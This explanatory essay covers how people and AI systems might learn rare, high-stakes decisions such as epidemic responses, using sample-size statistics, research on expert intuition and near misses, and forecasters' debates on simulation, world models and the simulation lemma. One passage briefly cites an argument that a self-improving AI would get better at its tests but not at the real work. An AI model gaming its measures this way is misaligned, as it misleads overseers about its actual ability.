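# Learning to make rare, high-stakes decisions without repeated experience

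## Why some decisions give a learner almost nothing to learn from

A government facing a new epidemic has to decide within weeks whether to close schools, restrict travel or order vaccines that are still in development. Like war plans and company mergers, these decisions are rare and high-stakes, and their results appear only after months or years. People and machines learn most skills by practicing and seeing the results promptly, but these decisions give them very little chance to do so. Researchers in psychology, statistics and artificial intelligence have therefore looked for other ways to learn to make such decisions well, and they disagree about how much these methods can help.

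The basic unit of practice is the trial, one real instance of a decision whose outcome the learner sees. A health minister may see one pandemic in a career, and many see none. The feedback loop, the path from a decision to its observed result and back to the learner, is also slow, and in an epidemic it has several lengths at once. Hospital admissions may change within weeks of a school closure, but any effect of the lost schooling on the pupils' earnings takes decades to appear. Whether the closure was a good decision may depend on the horizon, the length of time over which one counts its results.

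Many of the losses are irreversible, unlike those of a chess player, who can try a doubtful opening, lose, and play again. Nobody may therefore run some of the most informative trials. For example, a government cannot let an infection spread for a year just to find out how bad the result would be.

The world also changes between trials. The next pathogen may spread by a different route or affect a different age group, and the population's immunity will be different. Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations in which a system trained and those it encounters in use. This shift makes even the few recorded trials less informative about the next decision. People also react to the decision itself. Some stay at home before any order, and others ignore the order after a few months. In a war or a hostile takeover, an opponent studies the plan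 and tries to defeat it.

Decision-makers also see only the outcome of the option they chose. A government that closes schools can't observe what would have happened if they had stayed open. Neighbouring countries that kept theirs open provide some comparison, but they differ in many other ways. As a result, some mistakes can go unnoticed. A board that turns down every merger never sees how the ones it should have accepted would have turned out, so its record contains no evidence that it is too cautious.

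A learner can often cope with just one of these difficulties. A bank waits years to see whether a mortgage defaults, but it has many thousands of mortgages. A chess player faces an opponent who reacts, but can finish several games in an evening. An epidemic response combines nearly all these difficulties, and they make each other worse, because the longer the results take, the more the world has changed by the time anyone can use them.

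### Trial and error, and four proposed substitutes

In trial-and-error learning, people and firms repeat actions that brought them a reward and avoid those that brought a loss. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, a survey of one tradition of research on organisations, treats this process as the basic mechanism of learning. The machine version is reinforcement learning, in which a system follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. After each action, the system receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy so that rewarded actions become more likely, often repeating this many thousands of times. This procedure doesn't require an explanation of why an action worked. Without one, a single success carries little information, because it may have been luck, and the system has to repeat the action to distinguish luck from skill.

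Late results are hard to learn from. Between closing the schools and the final count of deaths, a government makes hundreds of other decisions, and no one can tell from the count which of them saved lives. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* also cites Levinthal and March for the point that learning from feedback tends to be myopic, since people notice feedback more readily when it is close to them in time and space. A finance ministry sees the cost of closed restaurants within the month, but no one can identify the people who would have fallen ill if the restaurants had stayed open.

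*How can health systems sustain lessons drawn from emergency contexts?*, a study of Colombia's health system after the pandemic, uses Levitt and March's three-step model, in which an organisation interprets its experience, turns the interpretation into routines, and evaluates how the new routines perform. People typically need a favourable evaluation before they agree to change course. After a single epidemic, no one can see what would have happened otherwise, so people can dispute that evaluation indefinitely.

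Researchers have proposed four main substitutes for the missing trials. Simulation lets the learner practise in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real environment and produces artificial outcomes. The simulator must be accurate in the respects that determine which option is better. Imitation learning derives a policy from records of what experts did, without a reward, so it needs experts who had themselves found a way to decide well. Transfer applies a skill learned in one domain to another, so it needs a first domain that has plentiful feedback and whose lessons still hold in the second. Model-based planning compares the predicted results of several actions before taking any of them. It uses a world model, which is a learned predictor of what happens next given the present situation and an action, and this model must remain accurate for actions nobody has tried. All four methods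 still depend on evidence about the real world, but of a different kind from repeated outcomes of the same decision.

### How many trials would be enough

Suppose that one response to an epidemic succeeds 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, and that a government wants to find out from experience whether they differ. Statisticians usually fix two error rates before they answer such a question. With a significance level of 5%, a comparison of two equally good options would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. With a power of 80%, the comparison would detect the real difference 80% of the time. Drug trials use the same convention, and INHN's *Potential sampling error in an RCT*, from a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, warns that a trial with less power may miss a genuine side effect. The standard formula for the number of trials of each option is

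n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.8416 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 387.3

Here 0.55 is the average of the two success rates, and the constants 1.96 and 0.8416 correspond to the chosen significance and power. The result, rounded up, is 388 trials of each option, or 776 in total, which would take about 776 years at one decision a year. Because the difference in success rates is squared in the denominator, a smaller difference requires many more trials. Options that succeed 55% and 50% of the time require about 1,565 trials each. Even 80% against 50% requires 39 trials of each option, which would take 78 years.

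A much smaller sample than a scientific journal would accept is still of some use to a government, which only has to pick the better option more often than not. After ten trials of each option, which would take twenty years, the one with the 60% success rate will be ahead about 59% of the time, level 16% of the time and behind 25% of the time. A government that chose whichever option was ahead, and tossed a coin when they were level, would therefore still choose the worse one in about one case out of three. Even this estimate is favourable, since it assumes that every result is clear and prompt and that the two success rates never change.

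People may not use all the experience they have, either. *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, a paper on choice from experience, describes a model in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. In the paper's worked example, a person making a 64th choice relies on about 44 past experiences if the last three outcomes include no loss. Just after a rare loss, the person relies on fewer than five, because few earlier situations were similar, and is then likely to give the rare event too little weight.

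A learner needs a far longer record to learn about the risk of disaster than to learn about ordinary differences between options. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. They recommended the statistical "rule of three", under which the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability is about 3/n if the event has not occurred in n cases. The rule works because the chance of n independent trials without an event of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is close to 3/p. According to *The First Positive*, a paper on interpreting medical tests, the rule agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point once n exceeds 30.

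To be 95% confident that a disaster is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a learner needs about 30,000 trials without one. Few institutions have anything like that record for a major decision. If a leader has made ten such decisions without disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk is still about 26% per decision, so the record is compatible with a policy that leads to disaster one time in four.

These figures apply to a learner who knows nothing except its own record, and nobody is quite in that position. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using outside knowledge when the record contains no events. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a statement of what one believes before seeing the data, and when the data contain no events, different priors meant to assume nothing can lead to conflicting advice. Using the cautious upper limit does not solve the problem. *The First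 Positive* gives the example of a test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the false-positive rate is taken to be the upper limit of 3/13,000, the chance that a positive result is correct is only 1.7%, compared with 100% at the lower limit of zero. A doctor who used the upper limit would dismiss nearly every positive result as an error.

A learner therefore seems to need a lot of outside knowledge, and each of the four substitutes can be seen as a way of getting it. But a short record can do little to correct a mistaken prior. If a simulator makes a disaster look a hundred times rarer than it is, ten years without a disaster will not reveal the error.

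### When experience makes an expert

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well under pressure without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have high validity, which means that the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship to what happens later. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

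Whether more practice would help depends on which condition fails. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasts to have roughly zero validity, partly because of Philip Tetlock's studies of expert forecasters. They list warfare with poker as an activity that is very uncertain but where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. If they are right, a general mainly lacks wars to practise in, and a good simulator could in principle supply some of the practice. More practice would not help someone forecast world politics decades ahead, because there would be no stable cues to learn. An epidemic response probably contains both kinds of problem. The early growth of infections is fairly regular, while the political consequences ten years later are perhaps no easier to foresee than other distant political events.

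Fire commanders are an encouraging example of learning from substitutes for real experience. In Kahneman and Klein's account, they built up their repertoire over more than a decade of real and virtual experience, and had probably imagined many more fires than they attended. On the scene they usually thought of a single option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a flaw, which is close to model-based planning. But they had learned how flames spread and houses collapse from the many real fires they attended. The same article gives a limiting case in which firefighters entered a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural support, and had had no opportunity to learn the rules of that situation.

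Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for learning hold. Intelligence analysts and finance professionals receive ample feedback on some short-term judgements, but Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on their long-term failures as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success at short-term judgements can make them confident in their long-term ones. Statistical models do not rely on feelings of confidence, and they often judge at least as well as experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical judgement beat clinicians in 63, did about as well in 65 and lost in 8. But they say such a model requires, among other things, a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A first response to a new virus meets none of these requirements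 well.

The best-known names for good and bad learning conditions, "kind" and "wicked", come from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. According to the summary of his definitions in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and absent or biased in a wicked one. His example of a kind environment is that of the meteorologist, who knows a lot about how weather systems develop and has current information for each forecast. For a wicked one, he borrowed the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted, and each case seemed to confirm his skill.

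Hogarth later developed the idea with Lejarraga and Soyer in a paper whose abstract Brooker quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). They distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it, and call an environment kind when the two match. Rare decisions are often wicked because feedback is missing, but some produce misleading feedback. If a government stops an outbreak early, few people fall ill, and critics can cite the low case count as evidence that the response was unnecessary.

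### Learning from samples of one or fewer

Organisations cannot always wait for a better sample. *Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on organisational learning, distinguishes between viewing a rare event as a probability to estimate from past frequency and viewing it as an occasion to work out what happened and what it meant. The sample-size calculations leave little hope of a good estimate under the first view. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) explored how organisations interpret rare events in the second way and reviewed two strategies for doing so.

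One strategy is to experience the event more richly. A health ministry can study how a single epidemic unfolded in each hospital, and ask doctors, teachers and shopkeepers for competing explanations of its course. The other strategy is to simulate experience. Its forms in *Learning From Samples of One or Fewer* include near-events, which almost happened, and hypothetical histories, which people construct by asking how things might have gone. The "or fewer" in the title covers cases where the event has never occurred. Klein's premortem, which Kahneman and Klein both endorse, is a similar, practical method. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down the reasons.

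In aviation, studying near misses as well as accidents gives analysts a larger sample. A Georgetown University account of airline safety research describes a month of surveillance data from four airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but at John F. Kennedy airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions. These near misses give analysts eight incidents to examine and could serve as training data for machine learning. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) goes further and recommends learning from ordinary operations, because slow changes and weak signals often precede an accident and analysts can look for them without waiting for one.

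People can draw opposite conclusions from a near miss. An airline can regard one as proof that its safeguards worked or as evidence that they nearly failed. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people tend to take more risk after a near miss they see as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they see as a disaster that almost happened. AIHA's article *Interpreting Near Misses* discusses why safety professionals see near misses differently from everybody else, and warns that trying to use a near miss to persuade people to be more careful will probably fail.

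Prior beliefs strongly influence which interpretation of an event people accept. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* lists wishful thinking, reliance on prior beliefs and playing to audiences among the reactions to the uncertainty of rare events. Studying one event in more detail does not remove these tendencies, and it may give people more material to interpret in these ways. March and colleagues did not claim that the methods they observed would reliably lead to valid knowledge, better performance or even agreement about what had happened.

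It is also hard to check afterwards whether an organisation has learned anything. Many researchers have reported that organisations improve after failures, but *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a standard statistical method in that literature can produce strongly significant evidence of such learning even when the data are random and no learning took place.

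## Three answers: practice is indispensable, replaceable or reducible

People who forecast AI progress have argued for years about whether machines could manage without repeated experience. They mostly discuss AI in general, and use wars, companies and election campaigns as the hard cases. Some say that real trials are indispensable because nothing else teaches the skill. Others say that they are replaceable because a system can learn what it needs from simulation, easier tasks or general knowledge of how the world works. A third group says that they are reducible because substitutes can greatly cut the number of real trials, though some will always remain. Few people defend a pure version of any of these answers, and several concede important points to their opponents.

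### The case that practice is indispensable

Some forecasters expect AI systems that can do AI research to build better successors, which will build still better ones, until they surpass people at every mental task. They think this could happen inside a datacentre that has little contact with the rest of the economy. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that it won't, because a system can get good at solving problems only if it has a source of them, and the only source is slow, expensive interaction with the real world. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He says a system that improved itself in isolation would get better at its tests but not at the work they were supposed to measure.

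Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they practise, rather than accumulating a general intelligence that covers everything. His evidence is that their abilities have been uneven. Systems that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam were far from able to practise law, and lost at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI systems, which describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to correct one observed failure. If training produced general ability, AI companies would have much less reason to pay for this piecemeal work.

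His next premise is that most of the material for practice doesn't exist. Language models, which are trained to predict text, learn from a great deal of writing about most jobs, but it consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, and rarely records the steps somebody took to do the job. Programming is an exception, because the code that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training on everything else to training AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing itself, on chess commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a popular game with plenty of strategy advice online. He says the language model Claude can write compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win.

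Reed argues that a system with no examples learns nothing, even if it could learn a thousand times more from each one. He is answering the common reply that future systems will learn more from fewer examples, as people do. He also doubts that the industry has a strong record of such improvements. He guesses that without the Internet, AI's progress in programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he claims that most other tasks still lack a comparable source of examples.

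Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't substitute for real experience. One is that a system practising in isolation has no reliable way to tell whether it is improving. He points to SWE-bench, which tests AI systems on repairing faults in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A system training to win the American presidency would have an even worse problem, because it could be graded only against someone's assumptions about how elections work.

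The other reason, which Reed calls more fundamental and more speculative, is that some information does not exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by buying or refusing to buy, so better data collection would not help before a product goes on sale. He attributes the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he concedes in a footnote that Ludwig von Mises stated it earlier. The same would apply to an epidemic if parents don't know how they will respond to a school closure until they have lived with one for a month.

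Reed also doubts that a system could arrive unprepared and learn quickly on the spot, since developers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which method of doing this works best. He compares the isolated system to himself before a game of Twilight Imperium, a strategy game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but the plan has almost no predictive value after five minutes. He admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess. He thinks AI far beyond human ability is possible, and expects it to come from deploying AI systems throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves to collect the data.

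Journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI at the start of 2024. Every simulator of a complicated system leaves things out, and its builders need to know how the real system behaves to decide which omissions are harmless. Lee therefore thinks realistic simulation requires real data and cannot replace it.

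He uses rocket design as a favourable case, since the physics is well understood. But building and launching a rocket takes thousands of steps, and one mistake can destroy it. Somebody may order a part that can't withstand the temperature, forget how fuel sloshes in the tank, or leave an item off the checklist. An engineer who knew enough about these dangers to put them in a simulator could usually avoid them in the rocket. So the simulator is likely to omit the failures nobody has thought of, which are the ones the designer most needs to discover.

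Lee's harder case is a Chinese leader who wants an AI system to plan an invasion of Taiwan. The system would have to simulate millions of soldiers and civilians in several countries. It would also need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan or its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is on each side and whether the American public would support intervention. The system couldn't deduce those facts from first principles, and China can't carry out practice invasions to collect them. Lee accepts that digital war games may be useful, but he rejects the claim that self-play in them could take a system far beyond human performance in a real war.

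He also accepts that simulation has worked where the task is simple or real data is plentiful. OpenAI trained a robot hand in a simulator to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, with some significant caveats. By 2021, Waymo's driverless cars had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, and the company could use the real miles to correct the simulated ones. Lee thought the cars still struggled in situations that are hard to simulate, such as a police officer directing traffic, which would require simulating the officer's brain to be accurate. His facts about Waymo are now nearly three years old, but his argument does not depend on them alone.

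In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the difficulty lies in judging strategies. Engineers can judge a bridge design on its own merits and test its strength before anyone builds it, but nobody can assess a strategy for a company or a country with confidence until someone has carried it out. Even then people may disagree, as they do about Jack Welch's years in charge of General Electric. The usual way of training AI systems requires a score for each of a vast number of attempts, so it suits designing bridges much better than devising strategies.

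Barak and Edelman add an argument about reinforcement learning. Suppose that a system receives a reward only after H steps, and that each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. If the steps are independent, the chance of reaching the end is

(1 − q)ᴴ

With a 5% risk of failure at each step, a system gets through 10 steps about 60% of the time, 100 steps about 0.6% of the time, and 200 steps about once in 28,500 attempts. The useful signal therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. AlphaZero could cope partly because chess allows few legal moves in each position, and because a program can return to the same position and try another move, which nobody can do in a war.

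They doubt that learning on the job would make up for this. A worker who reads and hears ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens, or fragments of words, in a year, and they expected future systems to train on about a trillion. The worker would need about 500,000 years to take in that much (the essay says 5 million, but its figures give a tenth of that). A year of experience would therefore add very little to what the system had already learned, and many of its fundamental abilities would be fixed before it started work.

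Their most distinctive premise is that sophisticated forecasting helps less the further ahead one looks. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result, so a sophisticated weather model beats a rule of thumb by a wide margin for the next few days, but the margin shrinks over longer forecasts and eventually disappears. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where large numbers of people react to one another. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and men who came to run firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They conclude that an AI engineer would have a much greater advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive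 would have over a human one. Their objection differs from Reed's, because more practice would not help either if the future were that unpredictable.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem they could easily train a system to solve. Patel thinks this misses why human workers are valuable. A person can learn how a particular laboratory prepares its slides from a few remarks and some experience, so nobody has to build a training programme for that task and then another for the next. Most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day, and they differ between workplaces.

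Patel expects AI systems to learn in this way eventually, though he thinks they may take another five to ten years to match people at it. He finds it plausible that, as the researcher Beren Millidge suggests, copies of a system could do different jobs and bring what they learned back to a shared model. The first thousand copies working as consultants might learn a great deal, and the next thousand rather less. A reader commented beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that such a collective could learn most jobs faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. Reed's remedy of wide deployment has the same limit, since it would produce plenty of experience of running shops but very little of responding to pandemics.

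### The case that real trials are replaceable

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman's essay in 2022. He agreed that AI systems would be at some disadvantage on complex skills that nobody can evaluate for a long time. Many people in his field held a stronger view, that the cost of training a system grows roughly in proportion to the task's horizon, so AI would be relatively bad at long tasks. Christiano listed several dissenting views. One is that almost all long tasks provide plenty of early feedback if you know what to look for. Another is that people are bad at long tasks too, so AI may not be at much of a disadvantage compared with them.

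The dissent closest to Christiano's own opinion is that most long-term planning is really short-term thinking about a long-term question. A minister deciding whether to close schools reads the evidence, estimates how fast the infection is spreading, thinks of an objection, and revises the plan. Each step takes minutes or hours, even though the consequences last for decades. If people use the same steps on other problems, a system can practise them on problems whose answers come quickly, and needs no separate practice at planning decades ahead. Christiano thinks language models provide some support for this, because they learn a good deal about how events unfold over years from the short task of predicting the next piece of text. He left open whether forming new concepts or coming to understand a subject deeply takes longer stretches of learning than this account allows.

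Barak partly agreed. He predicted that a car able to drive itself from New York to Los Angeles would do so by splitting the journey into many small ones, rather than by attempting the whole trip repeatedly and getting a reward only on arrival. Christiano expected that adding a small amount of training on final results to such a system would make it better at choosing steps without producing plans that no person could follow. The two agreed more about how AI would handle long tasks than about how good it would be at them.

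Christiano had discussed a related question earlier with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. They mainly argued about what goals an AI system would acquire, but this required a view about what it could learn to do. Ngo thought developers would find it very difficult to train systems by trial and error on real tasks with long feedback loops. He expected them to train systems to reason well on tasks with short feedback loops, then rely on that ability transferring to tasks with long ones. He argued that a system with a detailed understanding of the world can work out what an action will lead to, so it doesn't need to try everything.

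Christiano suggested several ways this might succeed. A system that predicts the next day well could apply the same predictor repeatedly to look further ahead. It could use deduction, which seems to carry over well from one set of facts to another. Or it could learn a general method for lengthening its plans. If it had learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and days into weeks, the same method might let it group months into years. Developers could also train it on gradually longer tasks, which would remove habits of reasoning that work only over short periods. Finally, the system could learn to predict what its own judgement will be a minute later, so that it can learn before the final outcome is known.

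Ngo was less willing to assume that a longer version of a task is the same task. Reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years. Someone who wants to increase their knowledge within ten minutes would ask somebody a question, but over a year they might do original research. He thought prediction could be an exception, because predicting well means much the same thing over any period, though this would depend on the kind of prediction. He had more hope for systems that learned to follow a wide range of instructions in mostly simulated settings and then followed new instructions over longer periods.

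Christiano thought that training on real outcomes might be feasible. He considered it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, for instance, and gave roughly even odds on whether results over usefully long periods would be too expensive to train on. He also saw a substantial chance that a system trained on people's assessments after a week would pass a check after a year and still fail over a century. He considered transfer from short horizons to long ones an open empirical question, but was confident that there were many possible routes to it.

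In a comment that Lee quotes and answers, Isaac King makes the bolder claim that a system could simulate the physical world, practise in the simulation, and train a neural network on the results, much as AlphaZero did with chess. King argues that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, which are the laws of physics. He says the real world offers vastly more possible moves, but that chess already has too many for a computer to examine them all, and programs succeeded by learning which moves were worth examining.

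King's original comment, posted beneath an earlier Understanding AI article, extends this to politics. He sees no sharp line between a game and international relations, since both have rules, players, incentives and payoffs. A general can't see everything the enemy is doing, but can assign a probability to each possible enemy move and choose the response with the best expected result. King imagines a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of physical data, including the output of particle colliders and telescopes, until it can predict the results of all sorts of experiments. Nobody would have to program a simulation of every particle in every soldier. Such a system would learn to predict people as a side effect, he says, since people are physical too. Another reader answered that the rules of real life are unknown, and that nobody had expected Russia to get so bogged down in Ukraine.

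Skyscraper construction is a stronger example for this side, from the same discussion. Engineers get new designs right the first time because they have detailed models of how such structures behave. One reader therefore asked why, if good planning can reduce the number of necessary tests to one, it could never reduce it to none. Ten failed prototypes are useful because of the information they provide, and there are usually other ways to get that information.

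Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who for years led AI research at Meta, illustrates the argument with a driver on a mountain road. A system that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff many times before its policy changed. The driver never has to try it, because people have a world model, acquired largely by watching how objects move and fall, and can use it to predict that turning towards the cliff would be fatal. Such observations are plentiful and carry little risk, and the same model can be used for thousands of decisions the driver has never faced. If LeCun is right, the lack of disasters to practise on matters much less for a learner with a world model than for one that relies on trial and error.

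### The case that practice is reducible

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) states the intermediate position most clearly. It observes that AI systems have repeatedly surpassed people where they could practise easily, and argues that high-stakes domains lack an environment for such practice. It proposes using a world model trained on real data as that environment, so that the system does most of its training and evaluation inside the model and acts in the real world only occasionally. Real trials are slow and happen one after another, whereas a system can query a model thousands of times in parallel.

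The occasional trials outside the model are for collecting data and checking that what worked in the model also works in reality. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* argues that developers should use the results to correct the world model as well as the system that trains in it. In the paper's definition, a world model has to represent how situations change, how good each result is, and which tasks are likely to come up. In an epidemic, these would be how the disease spreads, how deaths are weighed against lost schooling, and which pathogens a government might face. Records of past outbreaks can help to model how a disease spreads but are little use in deciding how much a year of school is worth.

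*From Word to World* (2025) reports a small experiment that trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on successful sequences of actions. Some sequences came from the real environment and others from a language model that acted as a world model. The four training sets contained 1,000 real sequences, 1,000 artificial ones, 500 of each, and 1,000 of each. In SciWorld, where a system carries out science tasks through text, the artificial sequences worked as well as the real ones, and the set with 1,000 of each did better than either alone. In WebShop, where the system shops on a website, the artificial sequences were similarly effective and the mixtures gave the steadiest gains. The largest set had twice as many examples as the others, which may account for some of its advantage. Both real environments are also programs that respond at once, so the experiment shows that a model can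 replace an environment where experience is quick and easy to collect, but not whether it can replace one where experience is slow and hard to collect.

How much such reductions help depends on how many trials were needed to begin with and how often the decision comes up. The earlier comparison of two epidemic responses needed 776 trials. If a world model cut that number a hundredfold, about eight would be enough, but most governments face fewer than eight epidemics in a generation. The same reduction would help a firm that buys a company every few months much more. Someone can therefore believe that practice is highly reducible and still agree with Reed that there will be too little of it for the rarest decisions.

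Some of the disagreement between Lee and King is also about degree. Lee's side accepts that more computing power allows more simulation and fewer physical tests, and denies only that the tests could ever become wholly unnecessary. In a later Understanding AI comment, evidently King's answer to Lee, the writer agrees that even a superintelligence would need outside data to inform its simulations. The dispute is over how much better than human engineers it would be at using that data.

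David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, might seem to side with Reed, because their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) calls for AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. Sutton presented its main ideas that year in a talk hosted by the Canadian institute Amii, whose *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes a move from learning solely from human data to learning through a system's own interactions. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports their warning that any fixed method of generating artificial data "will quickly become outstripped" as the system improves. That is a reason to doubt that copying experts, or practising forever in an unchanging simulator, would be enough.

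But Silver and Sutton allow some experience to come from outside the real world. According to TechRepublic, they suggest that the reward could come from a simulation in a world model, or from measurements such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. One of their successes is AlphaProof, which earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning by interacting continually with a proof-checking program. They also imagine a scientific system that works for a long time on finding a new material or reducing carbon dioxide. It would study real observations, run simulations and suggest experiments for people to carry out. This puts them nearer to the view that practice is reducible than to Reed's, although most of their examples provide a steady supply of measurements, which a war or a merger does not.

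### Where they part

Five questions account for most of the disagreement. The most obvious is whether to trust a simulator based on few real outcomes. Engineers trust their models of skyscrapers before construction, but those models rest on a long history of testing steel, concrete and earlier buildings. King's side concludes from this that knowing the parts can replace trials of the whole. Lee would answer that an invasion has untested parts, including the morale of the people involved. So the question is partly which decisions are like building a skyscraper, where the parts have been thoroughly studied and behave the same way when combined.

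People also disagree about whether experts' records contain the skill. Reed thinks that in most fields they contain talk about the skill rather than the skill itself. Christiano's 10,000 one-year plans would be better because they would show what people decided and what happened next, but they would also have to include what the decision-makers knew at the time and which alternatives they rejected.

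Christiano believes that long-horizon skill is mostly made of short-horizon parts. If he is right, Reed's argument about missing practice is much weaker, because a system can practise those parts elsewhere. Ngo's example of reported crime shows how Christiano could be wrong, since the ten-year version of a task may need abilities that the ten-minute version never does. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown quickly, but this does not settle whether Christiano is right, because the answers to those tasks can usually be checked soon afterwards.

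LeCun's example of the driver suggests that a system can judge an option nobody has tried, while Reed's example of the customers suggests that it can't. The driver can rule out the turn because falling works the same way everywhere. A company can't look up how customers will react to a product they have never seen, and perhaps the customers couldn't say either. A school closure involves both kinds of prediction, since its effect depends on how the infection spreads and how many people comply.

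Finally, better judgement has to affect the result. Barak and Edelman think its value shrinks as the time horizon grows. One reader objected that an AI system has to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would need to show that every such strategy fails. Kahneman and Klein's comparison of warfare with poker suggests another reason why better judgement may not affect the result. Good play in poker improves results over many hands, but a government may have only one epidemic to manage.

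## Practising in a simulator of the physical world

Simulated practice is most likely to work in robotics, because engineers know the laws of mechanics that a robot arm obeys and can usually check within minutes whether a policy that worked in the simulator also works on the real arm. If it did not help here, it would be unlikely to help with an epidemic. Policies trained in simulators often perform worse on real robots, a problem called the sim-to-real gap, but researchers have found several ways to benefit from a simulator they know is wrong.

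### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits the error in a simulator's estimate of a policy's value. It goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* by Kearns and Singh (2002), and it treats the world as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes the action its policy prescribes, receives a reward between 0 and R, and moves to a next state drawn from a probability distribution. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

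Because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), no policy can have a value above R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, values range from 0 to 100. Kearns and Singh treat roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps as the horizon, which is 100 steps here.

Suppose that the simulator has the rewards right but the probabilities slightly wrong. For each state and action, its error is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. Let ε be the largest such error. Since probabilities add up to 1, any excess on some next states is matched by a shortfall on others, so the simulator misplaces at most ε/2 of the total probability.

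Now let V(s) be the policy's real value from state s, V̂(s) its value in the simulator, and D the largest gap between them in any state. If P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities of each next state s′, the gap in state s is

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the error from predicting the wrong next state. The simulator misplaces at most ε/2 of the probability, and the best and worst states differ in value by at most R/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error about everything that happens afterwards, which can't exceed D. Therefore

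D ≤ γεR ÷ [2(1 − γ)] + γD

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ γεR ÷ [2(1 − γ)²]

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, values range from 0 to 100. An ε of 0.001 gives a limit of about 5, which is accurate enough for many purposes. If the simulator misplaces just 1% of the probability at each step, ε is 0.02 and the limit rises to 99. That guarantee is almost useless, because two values on this scale can't differ by more than 100 anyway.

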